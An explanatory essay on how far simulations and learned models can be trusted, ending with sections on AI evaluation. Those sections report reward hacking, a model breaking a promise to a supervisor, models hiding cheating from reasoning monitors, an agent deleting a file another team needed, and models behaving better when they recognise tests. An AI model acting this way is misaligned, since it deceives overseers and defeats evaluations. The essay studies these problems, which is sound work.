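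Durán argues that the score still gives no reason to believe that a particular person is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions. The network had no connection to any research on crime, and Durán calls such work "just a bunch of data analysis".

That phrase also seems to describe GraphCast, but Durán allows that pure data analysis can become trustworthy if the relevant scientists later assess its results. Durán's example is BenevolentAI, which searched medical data and proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib for COVID-19. Its developers had built in known relationships between genes, diseases and drugs. Durán imagines a version without those relationships that proposes the same drug. Researchers shouldn't accept the second system's proposal at face value, but they could come to accept it after clinical trials.

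The table shows which of these indicators presuppose a theory of the system being modeled. The classification is not Durán's.

| Indicator | Does it presuppose theory? |
|---|---|
| Code verification | Yes for a simulation's solver, no for a network's training code |
| Held-out scores and benchmarks | No, for cases like those in the test |
| Robustness analysis | Yes, to show that the models share a sound core |
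| History of implementations | Not to compile it, but usually to extend it to new conditions |
| Programming expertise | No |
| Subject expertise | Largely |
| Scientific laws and concepts in the model | Yes |
| Replication and trials | No |
| Scientific debate | Often |

Debate often depends on theory because theory gives critics grounds for an objection. Ennio Favalli and colleagues, for instance, warned that baricitinib could harm some patients because it blocks signals that the body uses to fight viruses. They could argue from the drug's known mechanism before anyone had counted the patients it harmed.

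A learned model can therefore have several indicators of reliability without any theory, but most of them concern cases already tested. Durán and Formanek also rated verification and validation highly because these methods draw on mathematics. Verification of a network lacks much of that mathematics, so trust in the network has to depend more on validation.

### Reliable over which cases?

A process is reliable only over some class of cases, and every forecast belongs to many classes. Pangu-Weather's record was good for tropical cyclones in general but poor for those that turned suddenly, and Typhoon Khanun belonged to both classes. Reliabilists can't say whether a forecaster was justified in trusting the model's forecast for Khanun until someone chooses the class. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. Choosing the narrowest class doesn't solve it, because a class defined in enough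 detail contains only Khanun, and the model is then either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable.

Durán defines reliability as a propensity, so it covers what a process would do in cases that haven't occurred yet. The definition, borrowed from the philosopher William Alston, refers to "an appropriate range of cases", so someone still has to decide which cases are appropriate. Durán answers that reliability can be local. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatment, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local doctors' best judgment, though this doesn't show who was right. Calling the system locally reliable describes what happened, but a hospital needs to know beforehand whether the system will be reliable there.

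Theory often helps engineers choose the class for a simulation, as the law of viscosity does for the ship engineer. Developers of a learned model have to test which differences matter, and they can only test the differences they think of.

### Rare but serious errors

Even with the right class, an algorithm that is reliable on average can make a disastrous error. In a 2020 lecture, Humphreys argued that this makes reliabilism the wrong theory for neural networks. Durán (2025) sets out the objection and tries to answer it in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*. A statistically insignificant but serious error, or SIS-error, is a radical and egregious misrepresentation that occurs too rarely to change an algorithm's measured reliability. Humphreys held that a single SIS-error is enough reason to stop treating the algorithm as a source of knowledge. A face-recognition program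 that makes one false identification in 10,000 comparisons, and no other errors, is right 99.99% of the time, but that one error could send an innocent person to prison.

Durán also discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost about 37 seconds into its first flight in 1996. Its guidance software had to convert a number representing horizontal velocity into a format that can't hold values above 32,767, and the number was too large. The code came from Ariane 4, where it had worked, so the software was reliable judging by its record.

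Durán proposes four conditions for protecting a judgment of reliability against such errors:

- If the same serious error recurs when people rerun the algorithm under similar conditions, they should treat it as systematic. Otherwise it may have been bad luck.
- An indicator counts in a new setting only if the methods and standards behind it are reliable there too. When travelers start wearing masks, border officials should suspend their trust in a face-recognition program until conditions return to normal or developers adapt it.
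- People may keep relying on an indicator unless a better one is available that would undermine their belief. Theories of crime, for example, should displace measurements of faces.
- Where an indicator is missing altogether, debate among the relevant experts can override the others. A system called NarxCare flagged a patient as a likely drug abuser because her pets' prescriptions were in her name, which doctors could have discovered by checking her history.

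The first condition works poorly for learned models. GraphCast gives the same forecast every time from the same starting state, apart from rounding, so nearly all its errors would count as systematic. A language model that samples its words at random has the opposite problem. If it gives a dangerous answer to a medical question once in 10,000 runs, a second run will almost certainly look fine. But if people ask that question a million times, about 100 of the answers will be dangerous.

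The other three conditions are sensible, but they mostly help people decide what to believe after something has gone wrong. Durán accepts this, since the aim is to preserve justified trust, not to prescribe better programming. Durán also replies that Humphreys comes close to demanding certainty, which no method can provide. The reply is fair, because human experts make serious errors too.

Whether people should keep trusting a system after a serious error depends partly on whether they can tell which other cases the error affects. Investigators traced the Ariane failure to one numerical conversion, so engineers knew the error would recur whenever the number was too large to convert. If a face-recognition network confuses two faces, its developers often can't say which others it would confuse. They have less reason to keep trusting it on other faces, even though its average accuracy has hardly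 changed.

### Trust by default

Some philosophers think that users of a simulation can trust it without evidence such as reliability indicators. *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments* (Alvarado 2020) traces this view to Tyler Burge, who argued that people may accept what others tell them if they understand it and have no stronger reason to doubt it. A right to believe something without evidence is called an entitlement. For example, drivers with a green light are entitled to expect the cross traffic to stop, unless they see a car swerving toward the junction.

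Burge also considered a mathematician who relies on memory in a long proof. Memory carries the earlier lines forward unchanged, so the proof still rests on mathematics and not on evidence about the mathematician's memory. He thought a computer could play the same part. Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms extended the idea to simulations. Because a simulation is less tidy than a proof, they also compared it to an expert, whose word people accept without following all the reasoning. Beisbart divided a simulation into stages, from the mathematical model to the finished run, and argued that scientists can infer each stage's result from the one before if they assume everything is working as intended.

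Symons and Alvarado (2019), in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, reply that trust in a simulation needs empirical evidence, good engineering and established theory. Alvarado's dissertation develops the argument. Programmers replace a simulation's equations with approximations, often for practical reasons, and the computer rounds the results at every step. Surveys of software have also found errors in one or two of every hundred lines. So good reasons to believe the equations, or to respect the people who programmed them, aren't enough to justify believing the output.

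Barberousse and Vorms can answer that nobody has time to check everything, and without some default trust most inherited knowledge would be unusable. Alvarado accepts that everyday life works this way but holds science to a higher standard, since scientists keep records and repeat experiments because ordinary memory and observation are unreliable. The two sides are partly talking about different people. A biologist may reasonably use a well-established simulation without testing it, but only because someone else has tested it.

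Learned models strengthen Symons and Alvarado's case. Beisbart's first stage is a mathematical model that scientists already have reason to believe, and GraphCast does not start from one. Even if the computer made no errors, it would be using weights that nobody had grounds to believe before testing them. The comparison with testimony looks better for language models, which present claims as true in words that people understand, as Burge's principle requires. But the principle no longer applies when there is reason for doubt, and some leading models guess at high rates, which is a good reason to doubt them.

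### Instruments and experts

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, concludes that scientists cannot trust a deep network in the way they trust either an instrument or an expert. Duede thinks scientists can still be justified in relying on such networks, but that test scores alone are not enough to justify it, because networks with equal scores can behave very differently in use.

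Some instruments work through a physical process. In a Geiger counter, radiation frees an electron from a gas, that electron frees others, and the cascade produces a measurable charge. People can trust such a device without a theory of how it works. Galileo improved his telescopes without an adequate account of how lenses bend light, and alchemists used litmus to test for acids long before modern chemistry. Other instruments, including simulations, work through a procedure that people designed from known principles. To trust an instrument of this second kind, scientists must know what those principles are and when they apply.

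Duede argues that a network is neither kind. A mathematical function produces its output, and that function could in principle be worked out on paper, so no physical process guarantees the result. Developers know how to compute the function but not what principles, if any, it implements.

The physical half of this argument is less convincing for a network that classifies photographs. A mole affects the light that reaches the camera, and the resulting pixels determine the network's answer, so a causal chain runs from the mole to the diagnosis. The practical difference from a thermometer may be the number of inputs. A technician can check a thermometer at every degree from 0 to 100, but a GraphCast forecast starts from more than 400 million numbers. Nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of their combinations.

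Experts differ from instruments because they have reasons that other experts can examine. A physicist may accept a theorem on a mathematician's word because the mathematician is respected and reviewers have read the proof, but that trust is reasonable only because a proof exists. Duede quotes the philosopher John Hardwig, who wrote that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. Duede argues that even if a network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can examine them. Methods that show which inputs affected an answer don't reveal reasons. They estimate how the network would have answered a slightly different question, and scientists don't evaluate a colleague that way.

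This part of the argument no longer applies to everything networks produce. When an AI system writes a proof that Lean accepts, mathematicians can examine the proof as evidence for the result, whether or not it reflects how the system found it. They can treat the system much as the physicist treats the mathematician, with less need for trust. A weather forecast from GraphCast comes with no such evidence.

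Duede concludes that deep learning needs a new category of reliability, perhaps one based on experiments on the networks themselves. Alvarado's work suggests keeping the old category. Alvarado argues that a simulation is an instrument, rather than a piece of mathematics or an experiment, and that scientists should test this made object as rigorously as their predecessors tested telescopes. A neural network is also a made object, so on this view it doesn't need a new category but must qualify as a scientific instrument. Alvarado sets strict requirements for simulations: strong theoretical principles, properly curated data and empirical evidence for the results. GraphCast has properly curated data and empirical evidence for its results, but little basis in theory.

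Alvarado insists on theory partly because predictive success alone would leave scientists no better off than worshippers who trust an oracle because its prophecies come true. But scientists could also record an oracle's failures and test it on questions chosen to expose errors. If it kept passing, they would have good evidence for its answers to similar questions. Duede's examples of litmus and the early telescope suggest that scientists can accept an instrument this way before anyone can explain how it works. Early users could point a telescope at a distant tower, then walk over to check what they had seen. They couldn't do that with the moons of Jupiter, so they had to argue that the telescope worked the same way on the sky as on the ground.

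## Trust in the institutions that build and test models

Most people who rely on a weather forecast have never kept a record of earlier forecasts or examined the model behind them. They trust a forecasting center, which publishes its errors, employs experts who can question the model, and has to answer for failures. In October 1987, for example, British forecasters gave the public little warning of a storm that killed 18 people. The Met Office, the national weather service, held an inquiry, and two independent assessors reviewed it. The inquiry led to more observations from the Atlantic, better computer models and changes to forecasters' training.

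Few people could check a simulation or a learned model themselves. The institutions that build and test simulations have therefore always done much to make them trustworthy, but some philosophers doubt that any institution can do the same for a neural network.

### Whether anyone can answer for an opaque model

*We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen 2023) starts from the view, shared by many philosophers, that scientists must trust colleagues whose work they lack the expertise to check. Trust in this sense is more than reliance, because it can be betrayed. A colleague who invents data betrays the people who used it, while an alarm clock that fails only disappoints its owner. Scientists also have to trust each other's value judgments. A biologist who sorts images of cells, for example, must decide how much evidence to require before calling a cell cancerous.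 Requiring less evidence catches more cancers but raises more false alarms.

This trust shouldn't be blind, so scientists train one another, review papers and keep records that others can check. They trust instruments indirectly, by trusting the people responsible for them, just as people who cross a bridge trust its engineers. A scientist can use an instrument without understanding it if someone else understands it and takes responsibility.

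Koskinen argues that this arrangement fails when a system is essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense. Nobody can know everything relevant about how the system works, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for the choices built into it. She thinks Durán and Formanek give a good description of how scientists use such systems, but that their account justifies only reliance, not trust.

She also considers whether a scientist and a network could together count as one responsible agent. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow this only if the person can monitor the instrument, and an opaque network prevents such monitoring. Andy Clark drops that requirement, but then nobody can answer for part of the "agent".

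Koskinen's argument faces a difficulty because Humphreys introduced essential opacity to describe simulations. If such opacity rules out responsibility, nobody could ever have taken responsibility for the IFS, whose individual computations no one can follow. Yet a physicist who wrote its cloud formulas can explain and defend them. The argument seems stronger if it depends on whether people can give reasons for the parts of a model rather than whether they can follow every step. GraphCast's developers can give reasons for their choice of data and loss function, but not for the value of a particular weight.

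### Peters's reply

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, objects that Koskinen asks for too much access to a system's inner workings. Taking responsibility for a system could mean either fully understanding how it works inside, or designing, monitoring and controlling it so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures. Peters thinks only the second is reasonable. Parents are generally liable for damage that a three-year-old causes, although they can't follow what happens in the child's brain. Scientists don't fully understand their own minds either, so requiring full understanding would imply that nobody could take responsibility for a scientist's conclusions.

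On this view, scientists already deal with opaque minds by checking them from outside, and developers and independent auditors can check networks in a similar way. Peters adds that Koskinen's standard could let companies blame opacity for failures that came from their own choices.

Koskinen replied in May 2024 that developers can be morally or legally responsible for a tool without being able to take informed epistemic responsibility for it. This seems a fair answer to the example of the child, because a parent can pay for a window the child broke without vouching for what the child says. She also held that someone must be able to explain, on request, on what basis a system classified its data, and that methods for explaining networks after training don't provide such an explanation.

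In June, Peters answered in *Living with Uncertainty* with the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. The neuroradiologist can point to the relevant region, describe her training and cite her record of accurate diagnoses. Developers can offer something similar for a network. Peters denies having said that reliability is enough, and also requires explanations sufficiently faithful to the model. Developers can test an explanation's faithfulness by, for instance, masking the features it highlights and checking whether the model's performance drops. Peters also suggests that trust and responsibility come in degrees, so a network might earn some of both, though less than a person.

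Peters is right that full inner access is too strict a standard. But the radiologist can also answer a question nobody has asked her before, such as whether an old injury could have produced the same pattern. A highlighted image can't answer it, and a developer might need a new experiment to do so. The methods for explaining networks also often disagree with one another. The suggestion about degrees therefore seems the most useful part of the reply, because it turns the question toward how much particular institutions can answer for. (A similar debate is under way about trust in AI generally. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends Baron's claim that people can trust unexplainable systems on good inductive evidence against Fan's objection that opacity rules this out.)

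### Blind prediction contests

Another reply to Koskinen, *Of Opaque Oracles*, uses AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample and argues that scientists can rely on an opaque system even if no one understands all that it has learned. Biologists had unusually good evidence about AlphaFold 2 because they already had a way to test predictions without relying on the developers' word.

That test is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which John Moult and colleagues have run every two years since 1994. The organizers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures have just been solved, or soon will be, but are not yet public. The organizers then publish only the sequences. Research groups submit predicted structures before a deadline, and independent assessors compare these with the experimental results without knowing which group made which prediction.

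The main score lays the prediction over the real structure and counts the percentage of residues that fall close to their true positions:

$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8}{4}$$

$P_1$ is the percentage within 1 ångström, $P_2$ the percentage within 2, and so on. If the four percentages are 40, 70, 90 and 100, the score is 75. Biologists informally regard a score of about 90 as comparable to experimental results. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4.

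According to *Science* magazine, AlphaFold 2's results were so good that the organizers worried about cheating. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, therefore gave it a protein whose structure his laboratory had failed to work out in ten years. This was a particularly severe test because nobody knew the structure, so it could not have been leaked. The prediction let the laboratory interpret its old X-ray data within half an hour.

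A blind contest prevents several faults that a developer's own held-out test can hide. Developers can't train on answers that nobody has published, and they can't test many models and report only the best. The organizers also publish every group's scores, including the poor ones.

A contest covers only the cases its organizers can collect. CASP's main test needs proteins with a known structure to compare predictions against, so it provides little evidence of how well a model handles disordered proteins like 4E-BP2. A biologist who wants to study such a protein can't rely on the median score of 92.4.

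### How ECMWF adopted a learned model

Weather forecasts are tested blind every day, because forecasters have to publish before anyone knows the outcome. ECMWF made use of this when it introduced AIFS. It began publishing experimental forecasts from the model in October 2023 and made it operational in February 2025, after outsiders had had more than a year to compare its forecasts with the weather. An ensemble version followed in July 2025. Operational status means staff support the model around the clock, so national weather services can build their own forecasts on it.

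ECMWF kept the IFS running beside AIFS, partly out of necessity, because AIFS starts each forecast from an estimate of the current weather that the IFS helps produce. The IFS also had a grid about three times as fine. Keeping both lets forecasters compare AIFS with the IFS and fall back on the IFS if AIFS fails.

ECMWF publishes the equations of the IFS and a list of its known forecasting problems. For AIFS, it publishes the trained weights. For both, it publishes forecasts and accuracy scores, and its notes on new versions include a scorecard showing which quantities each version predicts better or worse than the last. When ECMWF launched AIFS, it reported that the model beat physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%. ECMWF had an interest in that result, but national weather services have their own observations and could check it.

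This comes close to what Peters has in mind. ECMWF's staff can explain why they chose the training data, admit where the model does badly and withdraw it if necessary. But part of what Koskinen asks for is still missing, because if AIFS misses a storm, the staff may not be able to say which part of the model was responsible.

Higgs (2026), writing on a University of Reading blog, points out that people gained confidence in physics-based models and came to know their limitations through decades of development and validation, while learned models have not been in operation that long. But some of the old expertise transfers. Meteorologists have long calculated how a small change in today's weather would affect a simulation's forecast, and Higgs notes that they can do much the same calculation for a neural network. An experienced forecaster can then ask whether the forecast depends on the right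 things.

### When a field misleads itself

Outside checks are most needed when an entire research field has reasons to prefer favorable results. In 2024 Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed papers that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related problems, usually to get an acceptable answer faster than a conventional solver. Of 76 papers that claimed to outperform a conventional method, 60 had compared their network with a weak baseline, meaning a solver slower than it needed to be.

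A weak baseline can reverse the result. Suppose a network solves a two-dimensional flow in 1 second with an error of 1%, while a conventional solver takes 100 seconds and has an error of 0.01%. The network looks 100 times faster, but the solver is doing a much more accurate calculation. If the solver is second-order, making its grid ten times coarser multiplies its error by 100, which brings it to 1%. The coarser grid has a tenth as many points in each direction and needs a tenth as many time steps, so the run takes

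$$\frac{100}{10\times10\times10}=0.1\ \text{seconds}$$

At equal accuracy, the solver is ten times faster than the network. McGreivy and Hakim therefore asked researchers to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and to choose a conventional method that is efficient for the problem.

They also found evidence of reporting bias, the tendency to publish successes and leave out failures. If 50 groups each try a network on a different equation and it works for five, readers may see only the five successes. Each paper could be honest about its own result, and a reader who checked the code would find nothing wrong, because the problem lies in the experiments that nobody wrote up.

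This case is awkward for any account that bases trust on the judgment of a scientific community, because the authors and reviewers were experts and the papers had passed the usual checks. It also gives us reason to doubt that networks are always what needs supervision, since the networks had computed their answers correctly and people had chosen the comparisons.

Some later work has better safeguards. In a 2026 study of physics-informed networks, for instance, Musah tested the conventional solver with manufactured solutions. In climate science, Watson-Parris and colleagues made the code, reference data and baselines for ClimateBench v2.0 public, so a developer can't choose a convenient baseline. WP-MIP has a similar effect for weather models. These projects make weak baselines harder to use, but they can't reveal the failures of models that developers never submit.

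### An assessment with most of the evidence removed

Companies that develop leading AI models hold most of the evidence about them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some of this evidence private. Some of it could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives outside evaluators access to it and lets them publish their conclusions. The company says evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially.

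A company could remove the opacity caused by trade secrets if it published them. Koskinen's argument concerns a different kind of opacity, found in systems that even their developers can't understand, so she mentions trade secrets in a footnote and sets them aside.

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the work, with some fifteen interviews and access to internal data.

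In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators state that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company had the right to redact anything not already public, but the evaluators were allowed to disclose this removal and to describe the missing material in general terms. It included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

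### What a reader can infer

Part of the case is public. METR's main measurement uses an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. A reader can fairly conclude that progress on the benchmarks sped up, but it is much less certain that the rate doubled.

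For the rest, readers have to decide how much METR's word is worth. Suppose a reader initially thinks it equally likely that progress had doubled and that it had not. If METR would report a doubling in 80% of the cases where one had occurred and 20% of those where it hadn't, its report should raise the reader's confidence to

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.2}=80\%$$

If METR would report a doubling in 60% of the cases where it hadn't occurred, the reader's confidence should rise only to 57%. A reader who can't judge the conclusion directly from the evidence has to rely on how often METR would report a doubling when one had occurred and how often it would when one hadn't, and nobody has measured either rate.

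Some evidence suggests that METR is willing to displease Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

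Access also revealed uncertainty that outsiders could not have known about, because Anthropic left it out of its public report. That report, released in August, said that AI was not yet speeding up the company's research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was therefore close to the private estimate.

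Less reassuringly, Anthropic dropped midway through the work a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. A METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR deserves credit for disclosing all of this, but it still depends on companies for access.

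The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where he takes METR to imply that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published benchmarks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) This may be true, but we can't infer it from the redactions. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. It also said that it would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, a range slightly wider than the confidence interval from the benchmark scores. The hidden evidence evidently did not settle the matter, although the wider range also reflects doubts about how well benchmarks measure capability.

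### Evaluating the evaluators

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), published six weeks before the assessment, argued for a standard that the assessment didn't meet. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, accepts that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie. But she thinks they should not also have to trust evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions, so evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Otherwise a company could choose a friendly evaluator over a rigorous one, and nobody could tell the difference. She also thinks the science of these risks is too immature for auditing in the usual sense, because companies make few claims precise enough to verify.

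Her argument is persuasive, especially here, because so much of the hidden evidence was open to interpretation. Heavy redaction isn't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. However, the speed of research may be a more sensitive subject, since the evidence for it includes the methods that competitors would most like to copy.

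Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, but more evaluators would help only to a limited extent. Evaluators who rely on the same internal records could all inherit the same error, much as weather models trained on ERA5 inherit its errors.

Outsiders have been able to check simulations more easily than learned models. In climate science, many groups have run the same experiments for successive rounds of the CMIP comparison, now in its seventh phase. A new system automatically runs standard tests as soon as modelers publish their output. Climate scientists can't yet compare their projections for 2050 with what happens, so they depend heavily on this openness. Weather forecasters can be less open about their methods without losing much trust, because anyone can compare the forecast with the weather. An outsider who wants to check METR's conclusion about Anthropic doesn't have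 the data and can't compare the conclusion with an outcome the next day.

A partial remedy is to record predictions in advance, as in a blind contest. The material METR saw included Anthropic's forecasts of how a future model would perform. The company could give such forecasts to a third party before it trains the model and release them afterward, when they would be less useful to competitors. Evaluators could do the same with their own predictions. After a few models, outsiders would have some idea of how often the company and the evaluators had each been right, even if they never saw the evidence behind the predictions.

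## Models that are optimized against tests or can recognize them

Recording predictions in advance stops people from adjusting their claims after they see the results, but it doesn't help if the model behaves differently during a test. All validation assumes that, given the same kind of input, a model will behave in use as it did in the test. Simulations satisfy this assumption trivially. The IFS weather model, for example, applies the same equations in a test as in a real forecast.

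The assumption is less safe for language models and for AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as running code. Training may have taught a model to satisfy the test instead of doing the task. A model may also detect signs that it is being tested and respond to them.

### Choosing the best score

Suppose developers test 100 models that are all right 80% of the time, and each score has a chance error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The largest of 100 such errors is usually about 2.5 standard deviations, so the best model will score about

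$$80\% + 2.5\times 2\% = 85\%$$

If the developers test that model again on new questions, it will probably score about 80%.

Tuned simulations have the same problem on a smaller scale. A climate modeler who tries many cloud settings and keeps the one that best matches past temperatures gets a match that is partly luck. But long climate runs take so much computation that modelers can try relatively few settings, and most settings must stay within a physically plausible range.

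Training a language model involves a much larger search. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader is often another program, and training can reinforce behavior that exploits its flaws. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task passes the grader 60% of the time, a cheat that solves nothing passes 90% of the time, and the model initially cheats in 1% of attempts. If each round of training scales the frequency of each behavior in proportion to its pass rate, the odds of cheating grow by a factor of $0.9/0.6=1.5$ per round.

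After 20 rounds, the odds of cheating have risen from 1:99 to about 34:1, so the model cheats in 97% of attempts. Its pass rate has risen from 60% to 89%, but the share of tasks it really solves has fallen from 59% to 2%. Testing on held-out tasks would expose a score that was due to luck, but it wouldn't expose this cheating if the testers used the same grader.

### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

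Developers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes it from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on that reasoning. In a well-known case of reward hacking, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to go in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. The program wasn't reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a reward. A language model is reward-seeking without reward hacking if it considers faking a test result but decides not to because a grader would probably catch it. It does what its developers wanted, but it might not if it expected no one to check.

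Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, showed the same tendency. For example, if a model trains on 100 kinds of task, each with its own trick, training can reinforce any one trick in only 1% of attempts, but in every attempt it can reinforce the habit of working out what the grader rewards.

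This is awkward because varied training is the usual fix for a model that has learned too narrow a rule. But models will not necessarily become reward-seekers. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several related motivations that training might favor, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

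Ordinary tests can't detect reward-seeking when the grader rewards what the developers want, because a reward-seeker and a model that shares the developers' aims will then behave the same way. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader.

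They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another; in the other copy's, these preferences were reversed. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies couldn't imitate a description. If each copy then wrote code in the style it believed the grader preferred, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'.

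The documents had to include both preferences. In early experiments that included only one, models often inferred that other parties shared it, so a model that followed the grader's preference might have been trying to please users. Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time, which is good evidence that the method doesn't find reward-seeking in every model.

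They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
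|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the documents that described the grader as valuing honesty made the larger difference. A developer who saw only the 9% figure might have concluded that the model was honest.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, and the tendency to side with the grader grew more in some coding tests than in others. The result may also not generalize to other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking, though it doesn't refute the result for o3.

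### Penalties and cheating rates

Developers can penalize cheating in training, but the penalty then becomes part of what training optimizes. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model penalized for writing about cheating in its reasoning learned to keep cheating without revealing it there. Someone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have overestimated how much its behavior had improved.

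In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) used a monitor to detect cheating. They confined what the model learned from each detected attempt to a separate set of parameters, which they removed after training. This could also prevent cheating that the monitor had missed, although they tested the method only on small models with simple monitors.

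Leading models differ greatly in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, the rates for 20 models ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so rates can also vary widely within one company. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

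Gray Swan, an AI security company, keeps its test scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. Developers are therefore unlikely to have trained a model on them, but a model may still be able to tell that a scenario is a test.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also warns that it may miss some cheating. It uses a language model to find actions that go outside a task's scope or break an explicit rule, which it counts as cheating, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five leading models in the institute's tests of hacking skill cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. Cheating also makes models look more capable than they are. For example, NIST describes agents that solve a task by finding information they wouldn't have in the setting the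 test is meant to imitate.

### When a model recognizes the test

Conventional software can also behave differently in a test if someone programs it to. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More precise laboratory scores could not have revealed this, but researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road.

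In a language model, nobody has to program such a difference. Training can produce it if the model's behavior comes to depend on features that are more common in tests than in use. Let $f$ be the rate at which the model fails when it doesn't recognize a test, and $r$ the share of tests it recognizes. If it never fails in a test it recognizes, testers will see a failure rate of

$$f(1-r)$$

With $f = 10\%$ and $r = 80\%$, testers will observe a rate of 2%. Running ten times as many tests would only measure that 2% more precisely. Testers cannot calculate the true rate from it without knowing $r$. An observed rate of 2% means a true rate of 4% if the model recognizes half the tests, and 40% if it recognizes 95% of them.

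Several studies have tried to measure this recognition, usually called evaluation awareness. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Anthropic reported the same year that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being in a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit.

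A model that can recognize a test may not behave differently during it, so the effect on behavior matters more than the ability itself. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes joint work with Apollo Research on models that secretly act against their instructions. Training cut the rate of such actions in o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But models misbehaved less when their reasoning mentioned that they were being evaluated, so some of the improvement may have come from the models recognizing the tests.

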